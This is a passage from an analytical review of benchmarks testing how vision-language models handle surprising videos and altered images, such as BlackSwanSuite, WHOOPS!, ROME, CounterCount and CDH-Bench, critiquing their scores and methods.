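- the beginning, from 0 to 0.8t;
- the middle, from 0.8t to 0.8L;
- the end, from 0.8L to L.

In a nine-second clip where the unexpected event occurs at four seconds, the middle part runs from 3.2 to 7.2 seconds. It starts slightly before the event so that the beginning doesn't include the first signs of it. The researchers discarded any clip with a part shorter than one second.

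This rule doesn't guarantee that the event stays in the middle. If the unexpected event happens 17 seconds into a 20-second clip, the middle runs from 13.6 to 16 seconds, so the event falls in the end segment, which the model sees. The researchers found that the cuts generally worked, and short clips leave little room for this error.

The benchmark has three tasks and 15,469 questions. In Forecaster, a model receives only the beginning of a clip and writes what might happen next. In Detective, it receives the beginning and the end and has to explain the middle, which requires abduction. In Reporter, it receives the whole clip and describes what happened. Detective and Reporter also have multiple-choice and yes/no versions.

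### How rejected guesses became wrong answers

One annotator worked on each clip, in three steps:

1. The annotator watched the beginning and wrote three guesses about what would happen next.
2. After seeing the end as well, the annotator marked each guess as valid or invalid and replaced the invalid ones.
3. After seeing the middle, the annotator judged the guesses again and wrote a description of the whole event.

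In the multiple-choice version of Detective, the correct option is a guess that the annotator either kept or wrote in the second step. The wrong options are guesses that the end of the clip ruled out. These were sensible guesses for someone who had seen only the beginning, so a model that relies on its expectations and ignores the end is likely to pick one. In Reporter, the correct option is the final description or a guess that the annotator kept in the third step.

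Some clips had too few rejected guesses to fill the answer options. For these, the model LLaVA-Video described the beginning of the clip, and GPT-4o rewrote the description in the style of the other options. Of the 3,825 multiple-choice questions, 1,048 (27%) contain a distractor made this way. These distractors may be easy to reject, because they describe only what happened before the event. But LLaVA-Video and GPT-4o were also tested, so they had to reject options they had helped write.

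The correct answer in Detective only has to fit the beginning and end of the clip, even if the hidden middle shows something else. This largely answers the objection that a person who blames the cat for the broken vase has reasoned well even if a swan did it, because the sensible explanation is marked correct. But it also means that Detective mostly tests whether a model takes the end of the clip into account, and much less whether it would accept an improbable explanation.

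The answers depend on the judgment of a single annotator. Two students from the researchers' lab, who had no other part in the project, checked the annotations for 60 clips and rated their correctness at 9.6 out of 10, but found some mistakes. In one clip, the annotator rejected the statement that a car hit the sidewalk. The car does hit it at the end, but the footage is so poor that the collision is hard to see.

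### One clip in all three tasks

In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman. In Forecaster, a model would receive the part before the swing and write a prediction of what happens next. A natural prediction is that he will hit the woman.

For Detective, the model also receives the end of the clip. One multiple-choice question depends on noticing that only the woman falls to the ground, and all the models got it wrong. A yes/no question depends on noticing that the tree has come down. Two weaker open models, VideoLLaMA 2 and VideoChat2, answered it correctly, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

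In Reporter, the swing itself is visible. The models still accepted a hypothesis with one false detail, "hits the other person", when they judged it on its own. In the multiple-choice version, however, every model picked the right description of the clip from three options.

Reporter tests whether models can label hypotheses correctly, not whether they withdraw their own. The hypotheses in its yes/no questions came from the annotators, and the models answered each question separately, so they had no earlier guess to defend. The clip is therefore not an example of models refusing to change their minds after seeing what really happened, although The Decoder presents it as one.

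### The 2024 results

The researchers tested six models in late 2024.

| | Detective, multiple choice | Detective, yes/no | Reporter, multiple choice | Reporter, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9% | 59.3% | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| VILA-1.5 | 51.8% | 57.6% | 54.3% | 50.6% |
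| VideoLLaMA 2 | 53.5% | 57.7% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| VideoChat2 | 29.9% | 63.0% | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% | 50% |

In multiple choice, GPT-4o was 25 points behind people on Detective and 16 points behind on Reporter. The text of *Black Swan* doesn't always match this table. It puts the Reporter gap at 21 points and the gap on Detective's yes/no questions at 26 points, although the table gives about 22 for the best model on those questions. It also names GPT-4o as the best model on both versions of Detective, but two models beat it on the yes/no questions. VideoChat2's score of 29.9% is partly a formatting problem, because 35.4% of its replies didn't name any of the options. About 46% of the replies that did were correct.

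The human scores are the better of two lab students' results, which favours people slightly. If both students would get 90% right in the long run and each answers 150 questions, the better result will be about 1.4 points too high on average. The advantage is larger if one student is more careful than the other, but using the better result is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. *Black Swan* gives two different numbers of multiple-choice questions for the students, 150 and 100. 150 is more likely, since a score of 95.3% matches 143 correct answers out of 150 but no whole number out of 100.

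The 16-point gap on Reporter can't come from a failure to infer a hidden event, because nothing is hidden. Some of it may come from the frames the models received. GPT-4o got ten frames from each part of a clip and VILA-1.5 got five. In one clip, which *Evaluating Video Language Models* (Ravi and Chinchure, 2025) also uses as an example, a monkey grabs a plastic bag and jumps out of the window of a moving bus. The action takes less than two seconds, and none of the models mentioned it in their written descriptions.

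The written answers suggest that Detective is harder for models than the other two tasks. Human raters scored each answer's correctness from 1 to 5:

| | Forecaster | Detective | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.38 | 4.11 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 | 3.41 | 4.10 |
| Best model on the task | 3.72 | 3.60 | 4.25 |

GPT-4o's predictions scored higher than people's, perhaps because almost any sensible continuation is acceptable at that point. People were clearly ahead only on Detective, where an explanation has to connect the beginning with the end. But the human answers cover just 20 clips, and if ratings vary by about one point from clip to clip, a half-point difference could easily be due to chance.

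Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model used as an automatic grader, missed even this difference. It compared each answer with the annotators' guesses and scored three of the six models above people on Detective. The researchers attribute this to the same problem as in the frisbee example.

### What the yes/no scores can show

On Detective's yes/no questions, VideoChat2, the weakest model in multiple choice, nearly tied with the best, possibly because "yes" is usually the right answer. *Black Swan* does not report how many answers are "yes", but the question counts allow an estimate. Detective has 4,917 yes/no questions, one for almost every guess from the first step. Reporter has 1,762, which come from the second step, when annotators had to replace each guess they rejected. If every rejected guess got one replacement, annotators rejected about 1,762 of the 4,917 and accepted the other 64%.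 A program that always answered "yes" would then score about 64% on Detective, higher than any of the six models.

VideoChat2's 63.0% is close to that figure. A second clue comes from Reporter. In some clips, all of the annotator's guesses from the second step were false, so the right answer to every Reporter yes/no question about them is "no". The benchmark's validation half has 95 such clips and its test half has 224, so a model that favours "yes" should do worse on the test half. All six models did, by 3.7 to 9.0 points, and VideoChat2 fell the most, from 51.3% to 42.3%. The test clips may also be harder, but the models' scores on Reporter's multiple-choice questions changed much less, ranging from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

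The models may therefore have the same fault as the version of VideoLLaMA2 that labelled nearly every update a strengthener. Separate accuracies for the two answers would show whether they do, and anyone can calculate these for the validation half because its answers are public.

The wording of the questions may also have lowered the scores on Detective. In *Black Swan Suite (Y/N Variant)*, Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2024) define the Detective question as whether a hypothesis is possible, given the beginning and the end, but they prompted the models to say whether it "holds". A model that follows this wording closely might answer "no" to a hypothesis that is possible but unproven, and lose the point. Reporter avoids this problem because the whole clip is visible, but its answers can depend on small details, since annotators were told to update their descriptions "for any changes, even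 if they are minor".

Scores on the yes/no questions also don't rise with model size. A version of LLaVA-Video with ten times as many parameters, tested on a random fifth of the benchmark, scored 4 to 5 points higher in multiple choice than the small version did on the full benchmark, but slightly lower on both sets of yes/no questions. If the two formats measured the same ability, the larger model should have done better on both.

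The Detective yes/no scores are therefore weak evidence about abduction. The gap on Reporter is harder to dismiss. People judged 92% of the hypotheses correctly and GPT-4o judged 60% correctly, so the clips contain enough information to answer, and GPT-4o often failed to use it. The scores don't show whether it misread the clips or leaned towards "yes".

### Descriptions, chain of thought and hard clips

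In one of three further experiments on the multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave LLaVA-Video written help from people on 150 Detective questions. Its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 65.0% with descriptions of the beginning and end of each video, and to 68.6% when people also explained how the two differed.

One question involves a couple trying to dock a boat. LLaVA-Video first answered that the boat had drifted back and hit the dock again. After receiving a description of the ending, which mentioned that the boat was moving in reverse, the model correctly answered that the boat had bounced off so hard that they could not dock it. In another clip, a man lifts a box of wine bottles, and the correct answer is that the table wobbled and the boxes fell. The description didn't help, but the comparison stated that a shelf seemed to have tipped and that its contents were all over the floor.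 A comparison like this nearly states the explanation, so the second gain doesn't only measure how well the model follows events. Even with both kinds of help, LLaVA-Video scored about 21 points below humans.

The sample has only 150 questions, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing the same questions with and without help is more precise, but the gain of 6.4 points is still only about ten questions. If 30 answers changed, 20 for the better and 10 for the worse, chance would produce a difference this large in either direction about 10% of the time.

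The results for chain of thought have the same limitation. On samples of 150 questions per task, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on Detective from 71.8% to 77.1% (about eight questions) and lowered it on Reporter from 75.4% to 71.8% (about five questions). Step-by-step reasoning might well help to reconstruct a hidden event and do little for a visible one, but the samples are too small to show this. LLaVA-Video's results provide almost no evidence about chain of thought, since only 14 of its 300 answers contained any reasoning.

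GPT-4o sometimes relied on what usually happens. In one clip, a garbage truck lifts a tree, and the correct option is that the truck malfunctions and drops it. GPT-4o noted the green bins nearby, took them as a sign of routine collection, and answered that the truck would park and collect rubbish.

The third experiment compared clips whose hidden event the annotator had guessed correctly with clips where every guess from the second step proved false. Questions about the second group form the "hard subset". GPT-4o scored 57.0% on the hard questions and 67.1% on the others, and the other five models also did worse on the hard ones, by at least 4.5 points. About a fifth of the questions are hard, which is enough to rule out chance as the explanation for GPT-4o's gap.

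The researchers suggest that models may struggle with highly unpredictable events. However, the correct option in Detective is usually a guess from the second step, and in the hard subset those guesses were wrong. A model therefore generally gets the point there for choosing an explanation that fits the end of the clip but did not happen, rather than for finding the unpredictable event. The lower scores may instead mean that the end of the clip revealed less, which misled the annotator and also made the wrong options harder to exclude. A human score for the subset would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

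### No ordinary clips for comparison

BlackSwanSuite consists entirely of clips in which something goes wrong. To show that models do worse because an event is unexpected, the researchers would also need ordinary clips with the same kinds of questions, cut in the same way and annotated through the same three steps. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the gap between models and people comes from surprise or from poor video, brief actions and closely worded options, which would cause trouble in ordinary clips too.

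There is also no blind test, in which models choose an answer without seeing the video. The correct and wrong options come from different steps of the annotation, when the annotator knew different amounts about the clip, so their wording may hint at which is correct. The researchers say that models may prefer an option for its style or wording.

The clips may not have been new to the models either, since they are public YouTube videos and *Black Swan* acknowledges that some models may have trained on similar content. Such training would help most on Detective, because a model could recall the event in the missing middle. The models' 2024 scores would then be too high, and the real gap between models and people would be wider than reported. But the annotators' guesses were new in 2024, so the models in the table could not have memorised them.

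A model may recognise the genre of a clip it has never seen. For example, shaky footage of a child on a new bicycle suggests that the child is about to fall. An event that is rare in daily life can be the likely outcome in this kind of video. Adding clips in which the child rides away safely would show whether a model uses the footage or predicts a fall every time.

### Newer models and the 2026 challenge

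All six models in the table are now old. In *SPIKE-RL*, Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) added scores on Reporter's multiple-choice questions for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from early 2025. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 67.2%, and the 32-billion-parameter version, using the researchers' own method for choosing frames, scored 71.7%. They appear to have used the test half, where GPT-4o had scored 78.5%. If so, both Qwen versions scored below GPT-4o. They did not test Detective.

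In February 2026, members of the same group opened a public competition, *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026). Teams had until April 15 to submit answers to the multiple-choice questions, but not the yes/no questions, and were to receive separate scores for Detective and Reporter. According to *Black Swan Suite* by Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2024), the answers to 1,793 multiple-choice questions are public and the answers to the other 2,032 are hidden, which keeps competitors from training on the test. The workshop that hosted the challenge took place in June 2026 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. The workshop's proceedings, CVPR's *Cognitive Foundations for Multimodal Models* (2026), contain six papers, none of them a report on the challenge.

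The newest model scored in either *Black Swan* or *SPIKE-RL* is Qwen2.5-VL. Neither paper reports scores for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or their successors, so the 25-point gap on Detective, which dates from 2024, may have shrunk a great deal.

Results on other video tests suggest that it has. *Perception Test 2026* (2026) reports results on general multiple-choice questions about videos, where guessing scores about 31%. Individual models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78–83%, and a weighted combination of three models scored 91.4%. The best score on the questions added to that test in 2025 rose from 65.4% to 86.2% in one year. The test isn't about unexpected events, and one of the three models had been trained on the test's training set, but better perception of video should also help with BlackSwanSuite.

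Models may have improved more at choosing an answer than at writing one. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) used 100 videos from Ego4D, a collection of everyday activities filmed by the people doing them, and cut a gap into each. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 82% for people. On written summaries, graded by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 38% and people scored 78%. In a separate example, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor the small model GPT-5-nano reported anything odd about a video of water being poured into a cup, played backwards, though both noticed an artificial blue tint in another video.

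A higher score on Detective could also come from practice with its format. *VidBridge-R1* (2025) describes video models trained by reinforcement learning. It includes a task with almost the same instructions, in which a black screen hides part of a video and the model must deduce the most likely event. A model trained on many such questions might improve at them without getting better at abduction elsewhere.

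### Locating and explaining a surprise

The method that Ravi and colleagues used to choose frames also measures how much a model's expectations change during a clip. At regular points, Qwen2.5-VL writes several hypotheses about what will happen next and gives each a probability. It then receives the next frame and gives new probabilities. With P for the probabilities before the frame and Q for those after it, the surprise is

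S = Σ Q(h) × ln[Q(h) / P(h)],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h. Suppose a model gives 90% to the man hitting the woman with the pillow and 10% to his hitting the tree. If the next frame reverses these figures, the surprise is about 1.76. If it leaves them unchanged, the surprise is zero.

In a test on Oops! clips, the method had to find the moment when things go wrong. When asked directly which frames were surprising, Qwen2.5-VL came within a quarter of a second of that moment in 6.6% of clips, about as often as random guessing. Using the surprise score raised this to 60.0%, and further training raised it to 62.9%. People agreed with one another in 62.1% of clips. When the margin was one second, people were well ahead, with 88.0% against 69.1% for the method. The researchers also asked people to rate hypotheses for 100 clips before and after seeing the new frame. The surprise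 calculated from these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the surprise calculated from the model's probabilities before further training.

This is closer to withdrawing a conclusion than Reporter is, because the model produces the hypotheses itself. A small model can evidently shift its expectations at about the right moment if a program makes it state and check them at every step. When it answered directly from the clip, it missed the moment almost every time.

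Choosing more frames from surprising moments raised the small Qwen model's accuracy on Reporter from 67.2% to 69.5%. Using a program to pick frames by changes in colour had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 49.6%. A model's score on a short event can therefore depend heavily on which frames it receives.

The same study includes FunQA, a benchmark of humorous and creative videos in which the model sees the whole clip and has to explain why it is surprising. FunQA covers pleasant surprises, which are rare in a collection of accidents, and requires a written explanation instead of a choice. GPT-4o graded the explanations by their similarity to a reference. Qwen2.5-VL scored 66.8 out of 100 with evenly spaced frames and 71.4 with frames selected for surprise, while VideoChat2 scored 17.9. FunQA doesn't test whether a model would have revised an expectation, since the surprise is in view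 from the start. *Black Swan* makes a similar point when it describes FunQA as closer to captioning and conversation.

### Questions about road accidents

In *AccidentBench*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models on about 2,000 videos, 83% of them showing vehicle accidents and the rest showing ships and aircraft. The videos average 56 seconds, much longer than those in BlackSwanSuite. Some questions are about time, such as how many moving cars came from the opposite direction in the third of several accidents. Others are about space, such as where a red vehicle is relative to a bus driver. A third kind is about intentions and alternatives, such as what the driver at fault should have done to avoid the crash.

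Each question has three versions. The easy version offers about three ranges to choose from, the medium version six, and the hard version a list of exact answers.

| Vehicle accidents | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, long videos only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 48.3% | 37.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 40.6% | 31.1% | 18.7% |

Part of the drop in scores from the easy version to the medium one comes from having more answer options, because random guessing scores about 33% on the easy version and 17% on the medium one. GPT-5 closes 32% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the easy version and 38% on the medium one, so it did not get worse by this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, falling from 37% to 29%.

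The low scores on long videos come from 150 questions, of which GPT-5 answered 27 correctly (18.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28 (18.7%). Both did much better on short videos, where GPT-5 scored 45.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.8% on the hard version. On long videos, GPT-5 correctly answered 34% of the questions about space, but only 10% of those about time and 10% of those about intentions.

AccidentBench shows that models from 2025 still had trouble following real accidents, which matters for their use in vehicles. It reveals less about whether expectations mislead them. A crash is unusual, but nobody strongly expects a particular number of oncoming cars. The questions about avoiding a crash are closer to everyday reasoning, though they require a plan rather than an explanation. Gu and colleagues also give no human score alongside these results, and people may also find it difficult to count the cars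 in the third collision of a long video.

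## Tests built on constructed images that break common sense

With an image generator or a short program, researchers can choose which expectation an image breaks and make an ordinary image that matches it in every other way. Accident videos don't allow that choice, because nobody planned their surprises, and they rarely come with a matching ordinary clip. To build a test, researchers take a familiar subject, change one fact about it, such as the number of a puma's legs, and ask about that fact. A model has probably used the picture if it gives the number shown, and has probably relied on its prior if it gives the usual number. A model's bias rate is the share of altered images for which it gives the usual answer.

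### WHOOPS! and ROME

In *Breaking Common Sense*, Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues (2023) asked 30 designers to think of two things that often appear together and then replace one of them. In one picture, Albert Einstein holds a smartphone instead of a notebook. The designers made 500 such pictures with image generators, trying about 25 versions of each, and the researchers named the collection WHOOPS!

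The hardest task was to explain in one sentence what makes a picture strange. Crowd workers accepted 95% of the explanations that people wrote, but only 27% of those by the best version of BLIP-2, a vision-language model that the researchers had trained on part of the collection. They accepted 33% when the language model GPT-3 wrote the explanation from BLIP-2's description of the picture, and 68% when GPT-3 used a person's description instead. More than half of the gap between GPT-3 and people therefore came from BLIP-2 descriptions that were wrong or left out the odd detail.

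The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. In a later round, an automatic grader compared each explanation with a reference. Given the human descriptions, GPT-4 scored 69% and Llama-2-7B, a far smaller model, scored 71%. GPT-4 surely contains more information about Einstein's lifetime and the history of the telephone, so the references or the grader may have limited the scores to about 70%.

Of the tests in this section, this task comes closest to abduction, because the model has to identify what needs explaining. But it covers only the beginning of Peirce's schema. A good answer explains that the picture is surprising because smartphones didn't exist in Einstein's lifetime. It doesn't have to include a hypothesis that would make the picture unsurprising, such as that the man is an actor on a break.

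In an easier task, models sorted 100 strange pictures and 100 normal counterparts into "weird" and "normal". This tests only whether a model detects an oddity. The best model got 73% right, and people got 92%. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) includes an enlarged version of the task.

Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *ROME*, asked about plain visual facts rather than explanations. They started from a database of what objects usually look like, chose the rarest colour, shape or material for each object, and had the image generator DALL-E 2 draw the object that way. They also reversed the relative sizes of objects and put things in unusual places, such as a goldfish next to its bowl. The dataset contains 1,563 images.

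Each fact gets two questions. For a black clementine, the model must answer "no" when asked if the clementine is orange and "yes" when asked if it is black, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. The six models, all from 2023 or earlier, generally recognised the objects, but most did poorly on their attributes and positions. Most also did poorly on general questions, such as whether clementines are normally orange, and often gave contradictory answers to the two questions in a pair. If a model can't consistently answer that clementines are orange, its mistake about the black one is weak evidence that it relied on a prior instead of the image.

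### Five models and a five-legged puma

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) first checked that five models knew the usual facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then showed them altered pictures on seven topics, 1,392 images in all, counting each picture at three sizes.

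| Topic | What the researchers changed | Correct answers | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | The number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
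| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that really do differ | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The average of 17.05% overstates how well the models counted. The illusions come with yes/no questions, and about half of the illusions are in their original form, so guessing scores 50%. In the grids, which the researchers invented, the "usual" answer is the one that fits the neighbouring cells and doesn't depend on knowledge of the world. On the other five topics, where the models count parts of something familiar, average accuracy was 9.2% and the bias rate was 87.5%.

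One of the altered animals is a puma with five legs. The correct answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" is therefore five, not the usual four. The question mentions neither number, so its wording can't bias the model towards four. Across the 68 five-legged mammals, the models counted correctly 2.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The models also had to answer "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", for which the correct answer is "no" for the altered puma. On such questions, they scored 100% on original pictures and 25.11% on altered ones. This result is weaker evidence than the counts, because "yes" is correct for every original picture and "no" for every altered one. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures. Also asking whether the animal has five legs, as in ROME's pairs, would show whether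 a model's errors come from prior knowledge about pumas or from a tendency to answer "yes".

The same doubt applies to a test in which the models saw the original and altered animals side by side and had to say whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the models gave it only 11.76% of the time.

### What moved the models off the usual answer

Vo and colleagues raised the models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 19.75% by asking them to double-check their answers, and to 18.92% by telling them beforehand to rely only on what was visible. Accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56% when the researchers printed the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes.

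Removing the background had a much larger effect. The researchers cut the relevant object out of each photograph and redrew the flags, boards and other diagrams without their familiar surroundings. With fewer cues to the usual answer, the models gave it less often, and the bias rate fell by 41 points to 35.12%. Accuracy rose by only 21 points, to 38.14%, because other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%.

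In an experiment with the animal images, the researchers gave o4-mini two labelled examples, one of them an animal with an abnormal number of legs, and a hint that the animal it was being asked about was unusual too. Its bias rate fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, so it mostly stopped answering "four" but still rarely gave the correct count. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so expecting the usual number of legs seems to have been a much larger part of the problem for that model.

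Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, which scored 30.72% and 17.71% on the main questions. GPT-5 improved very unevenly, counting chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time but animal legs only 4.76%.

### CounterCount and smaller numbers

A perfect score on the original pictures shows that a model knows the usual numbers, but it doesn't show that the model can count. A model that remembers that a Go board has 19 lines in each direction doesn't need to count them. If the picture has 20 lines instead, a model that can't count that high will probably still answer 19, and its error will look like bias.

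Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, make this objection to earlier tests and use mostly small numbers instead. Their 554 pairs of images cover 379 subjects, from giraffes to the Starbucks logo. An image generator drew each subject normally, then edited the picture to change the number of one part. The researchers checked every pair by hand. The model being tested chooses among four numbers, including the correct one and the usual one.

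Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the originals and 49.5% on the altered images. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number made up 77% of their errors, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the original images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B did better on the altered images, with 64.6% and 62.1%, and also beat GPT-5.6 Luna, the other proprietary model. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning and limited answers to 128 tokens, so these scores may understate what the models can do. When the researchers allowed reasoning in four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points.

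Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. When the edit removed something, such as one of a cat's four legs, the models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when the edit added something. Counting ability also mattered, even with small numbers. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

Humans scored 98.9% on the original images and 97.5% on the altered ones, but the comparison favours people. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, which would be right about 98% of the time even if each person were independently right only 70% of the time. The participants had also passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were abnormal, so they knew to expect abnormal images.

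Alzahrani and colleagues partly corrected for the second advantage by warning the models that some images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what they saw. This raised accuracy on altered images from 49.5% to 53.8%, so knowing what to expect explains little of the gap.

The average score is 49.5% on this test and 17.05% on the older test by Vo and colleagues, but the difference doesn't show that newer models are three times as good. Vo and colleagues gave no list of numbers to choose from in the counting questions, and many of their pictures differ from the original by one small part, which is harder to spot than a giraffe with five heads.

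### CDH-Bench: counts, attributes and relations

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests more than counting. A third of its 300 image pairs change a number, a third change an attribute, such as the colour of a banana, and a third change a relation, as in a picture of mice hunting a cat. Both images in a pair come with the same questions, unlike the images in ContraSense's typical and counterintuitive sets. The bias rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of errors that matched common sense.

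| Model | Yes/no, normal | Yes/no, altered | Multiple choice, normal | Multiple choice, altered | Bias rate, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.3% | 83.7% | 94.3% | 71.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0% | 75.9% | 95.6% | 74.4% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.3% | 75.7% | 94.0% | 64.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% | 30.1% |
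| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.3% | 64.0% | 94.3% | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The models differ much more on the altered images than on the normal ones. In multiple choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79% on altered counts and 80% on normal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 48% and 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made more mistakes than the others on normal images, which suggests that it may have been more likely to find something odd in any picture. Chen and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a cautious model answers "no" more often to questions such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", which helps on altered images and hurts on normal ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.0% over the two kinds of image in the yes/no format, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4.

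Average accuracy on altered images fell from 75.24% with yes/no questions to 66.90% with multiple choice, but guessing would also be right less often in multiple choice, 25% of the time instead of 50%. The models closed about 50% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the yes/no questions and about 56% in multiple choice. The lower accuracy therefore isn't evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models are more likely to fall back on common sense when the usual answer is among the options.

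Some of the multiple-choice questions also give away that something is wrong. "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" is a hint if one hand has six fingers, but misleading if both have five. Even with the hint, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, a very small model, got the six-fingered hand wrong. In part of its chain of thought, it counts five fingers by listing the thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky. That list always has five entries, so the count came from the model's prior about hands rather than from the image.

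Results are mixed on whether larger models and longer reasoning help. In CDH-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 46.0% on altered images in multiple choice, and its thinking version scored 60.5%, a gain of 14.5 points compared with 3.8 in CounterCount. Accuracy on altered images mostly rose with model size in both tests. But Vo and colleagues found that bias increased with size in two older model families. Qwen2.5-VL had a bias rate of 53% with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 72 billion, though its accuracy differed by less than three points. A small model may give the usual answer less often because it knows less or counts less reliably.

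### Artefacts, impossible animals and tiny details

Constructed images are useful mainly because two pictures can be almost identical except for the fact being tested. If a model is right about the normal picture and wrong about the altered one, the lighting and the wording of the question can't explain the error. However, the altered picture may be harder to make out.

Image generators also have priors. When Vo and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Of more than 21,000 images that DALL-E 2 generated for ROME, only 1,263 passed the filters, and the researchers made another 300 by hand. An image that is hard to generate may contain blurred or distorted parts that cause a vision-language model to fail for reasons unrelated to common sense.

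Bitton-Guetta and colleagues tested whether models struggle simply because images are artificial, using sets of three similar images: a real photograph, a normal generated picture and a strange generated one. BLIP-2 correctly captioned about 89% of both the photographs and the normal generated pictures, but only 49% of the strange ones. For example, it described a pair of ice skates on a wooden basketball court as being on an ice rink. The errors therefore weren't due to the images being artificial. Vo and colleagues provide further evidence, since they drew their flags, chess positions and game boards with a program instead of an image generator, and the models still failed.

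The altered detail may also be too small. The five models were right about 17.57% of the altered shoe logos but only 0.44% of the altered car logos, which take up much less of the picture. Enlarging the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%. Vo and colleagues tested people only on the animals, so the study doesn't show how many would have noticed the extra circle on a distant Audi.

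The animals' legs are easy enough to see. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time, and those who saw it for a fifth of a second did so 50% of the time. Moondream-2B, a small model that counts by marking the position of each object, was correct on 74.36% of the animals.

A more basic objection is that five-legged pumas hardly exist. An apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail or another animal's leg, so four is the better guess, just as the cat was the better guess for what broke the vase. A model might even recognise the picture as a fake and still answer four, since the question is about "this animal" and not about the picture.

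This defence can't explain most of the errors. A sensible viewer who suspected a stray tail would look for one, and people had checked that the extra leg in these pictures was clearly visible. When CounterCount warned the models that images might be altered and told them to report what they saw, accuracy improved by only 4.3 points. The defence does limit what the scores mean in practice. A model that wrongly counts four legs on a puma may still do well on unusual things in the real world, where an odd shape is more likely to be genuine. Researchers can find out only by testing it on rare but real scenes.

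### Noticing an oddity, explaining it and revising a belief

A model could correctly count five legs on a puma without detecting that pumas normally have four. Asking it to classify images as weird or normal, or to explain in an open-ended answer what is strange about them, tests more directly whether it detects the oddity.

Explaining the puma's extra leg would also require a hypothesis about its cause. The leg could be a birth defect, part of a second animal or the work of an image editor, and each hypothesis predicts other details a viewer could check, such as a second tail or a shadow that doesn't match. ROME, CounterCount and the tests by Vo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues never require models to form such a hypothesis. WHOOPS! has models identify which expectation a picture breaks, but the newest models in its published results date from 2023.

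These tests reveal even less about revision, because the usual answer is a belief the model already held, not a conclusion it drew from evidence and must now withdraw. Asking the model to double-check comes closest to testing revision, because the model has already answered, but the request adds no new evidence. Looking again helped in the image swaps of Shi and colleagues, where the models' earlier reasoning had misled them. With the puma, the model's first reading is already wrong, and another look tends to produce the same answer. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each question five times, the models gave their most frequent answer about 93% of the time.

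## Tests built on rare but real scenes

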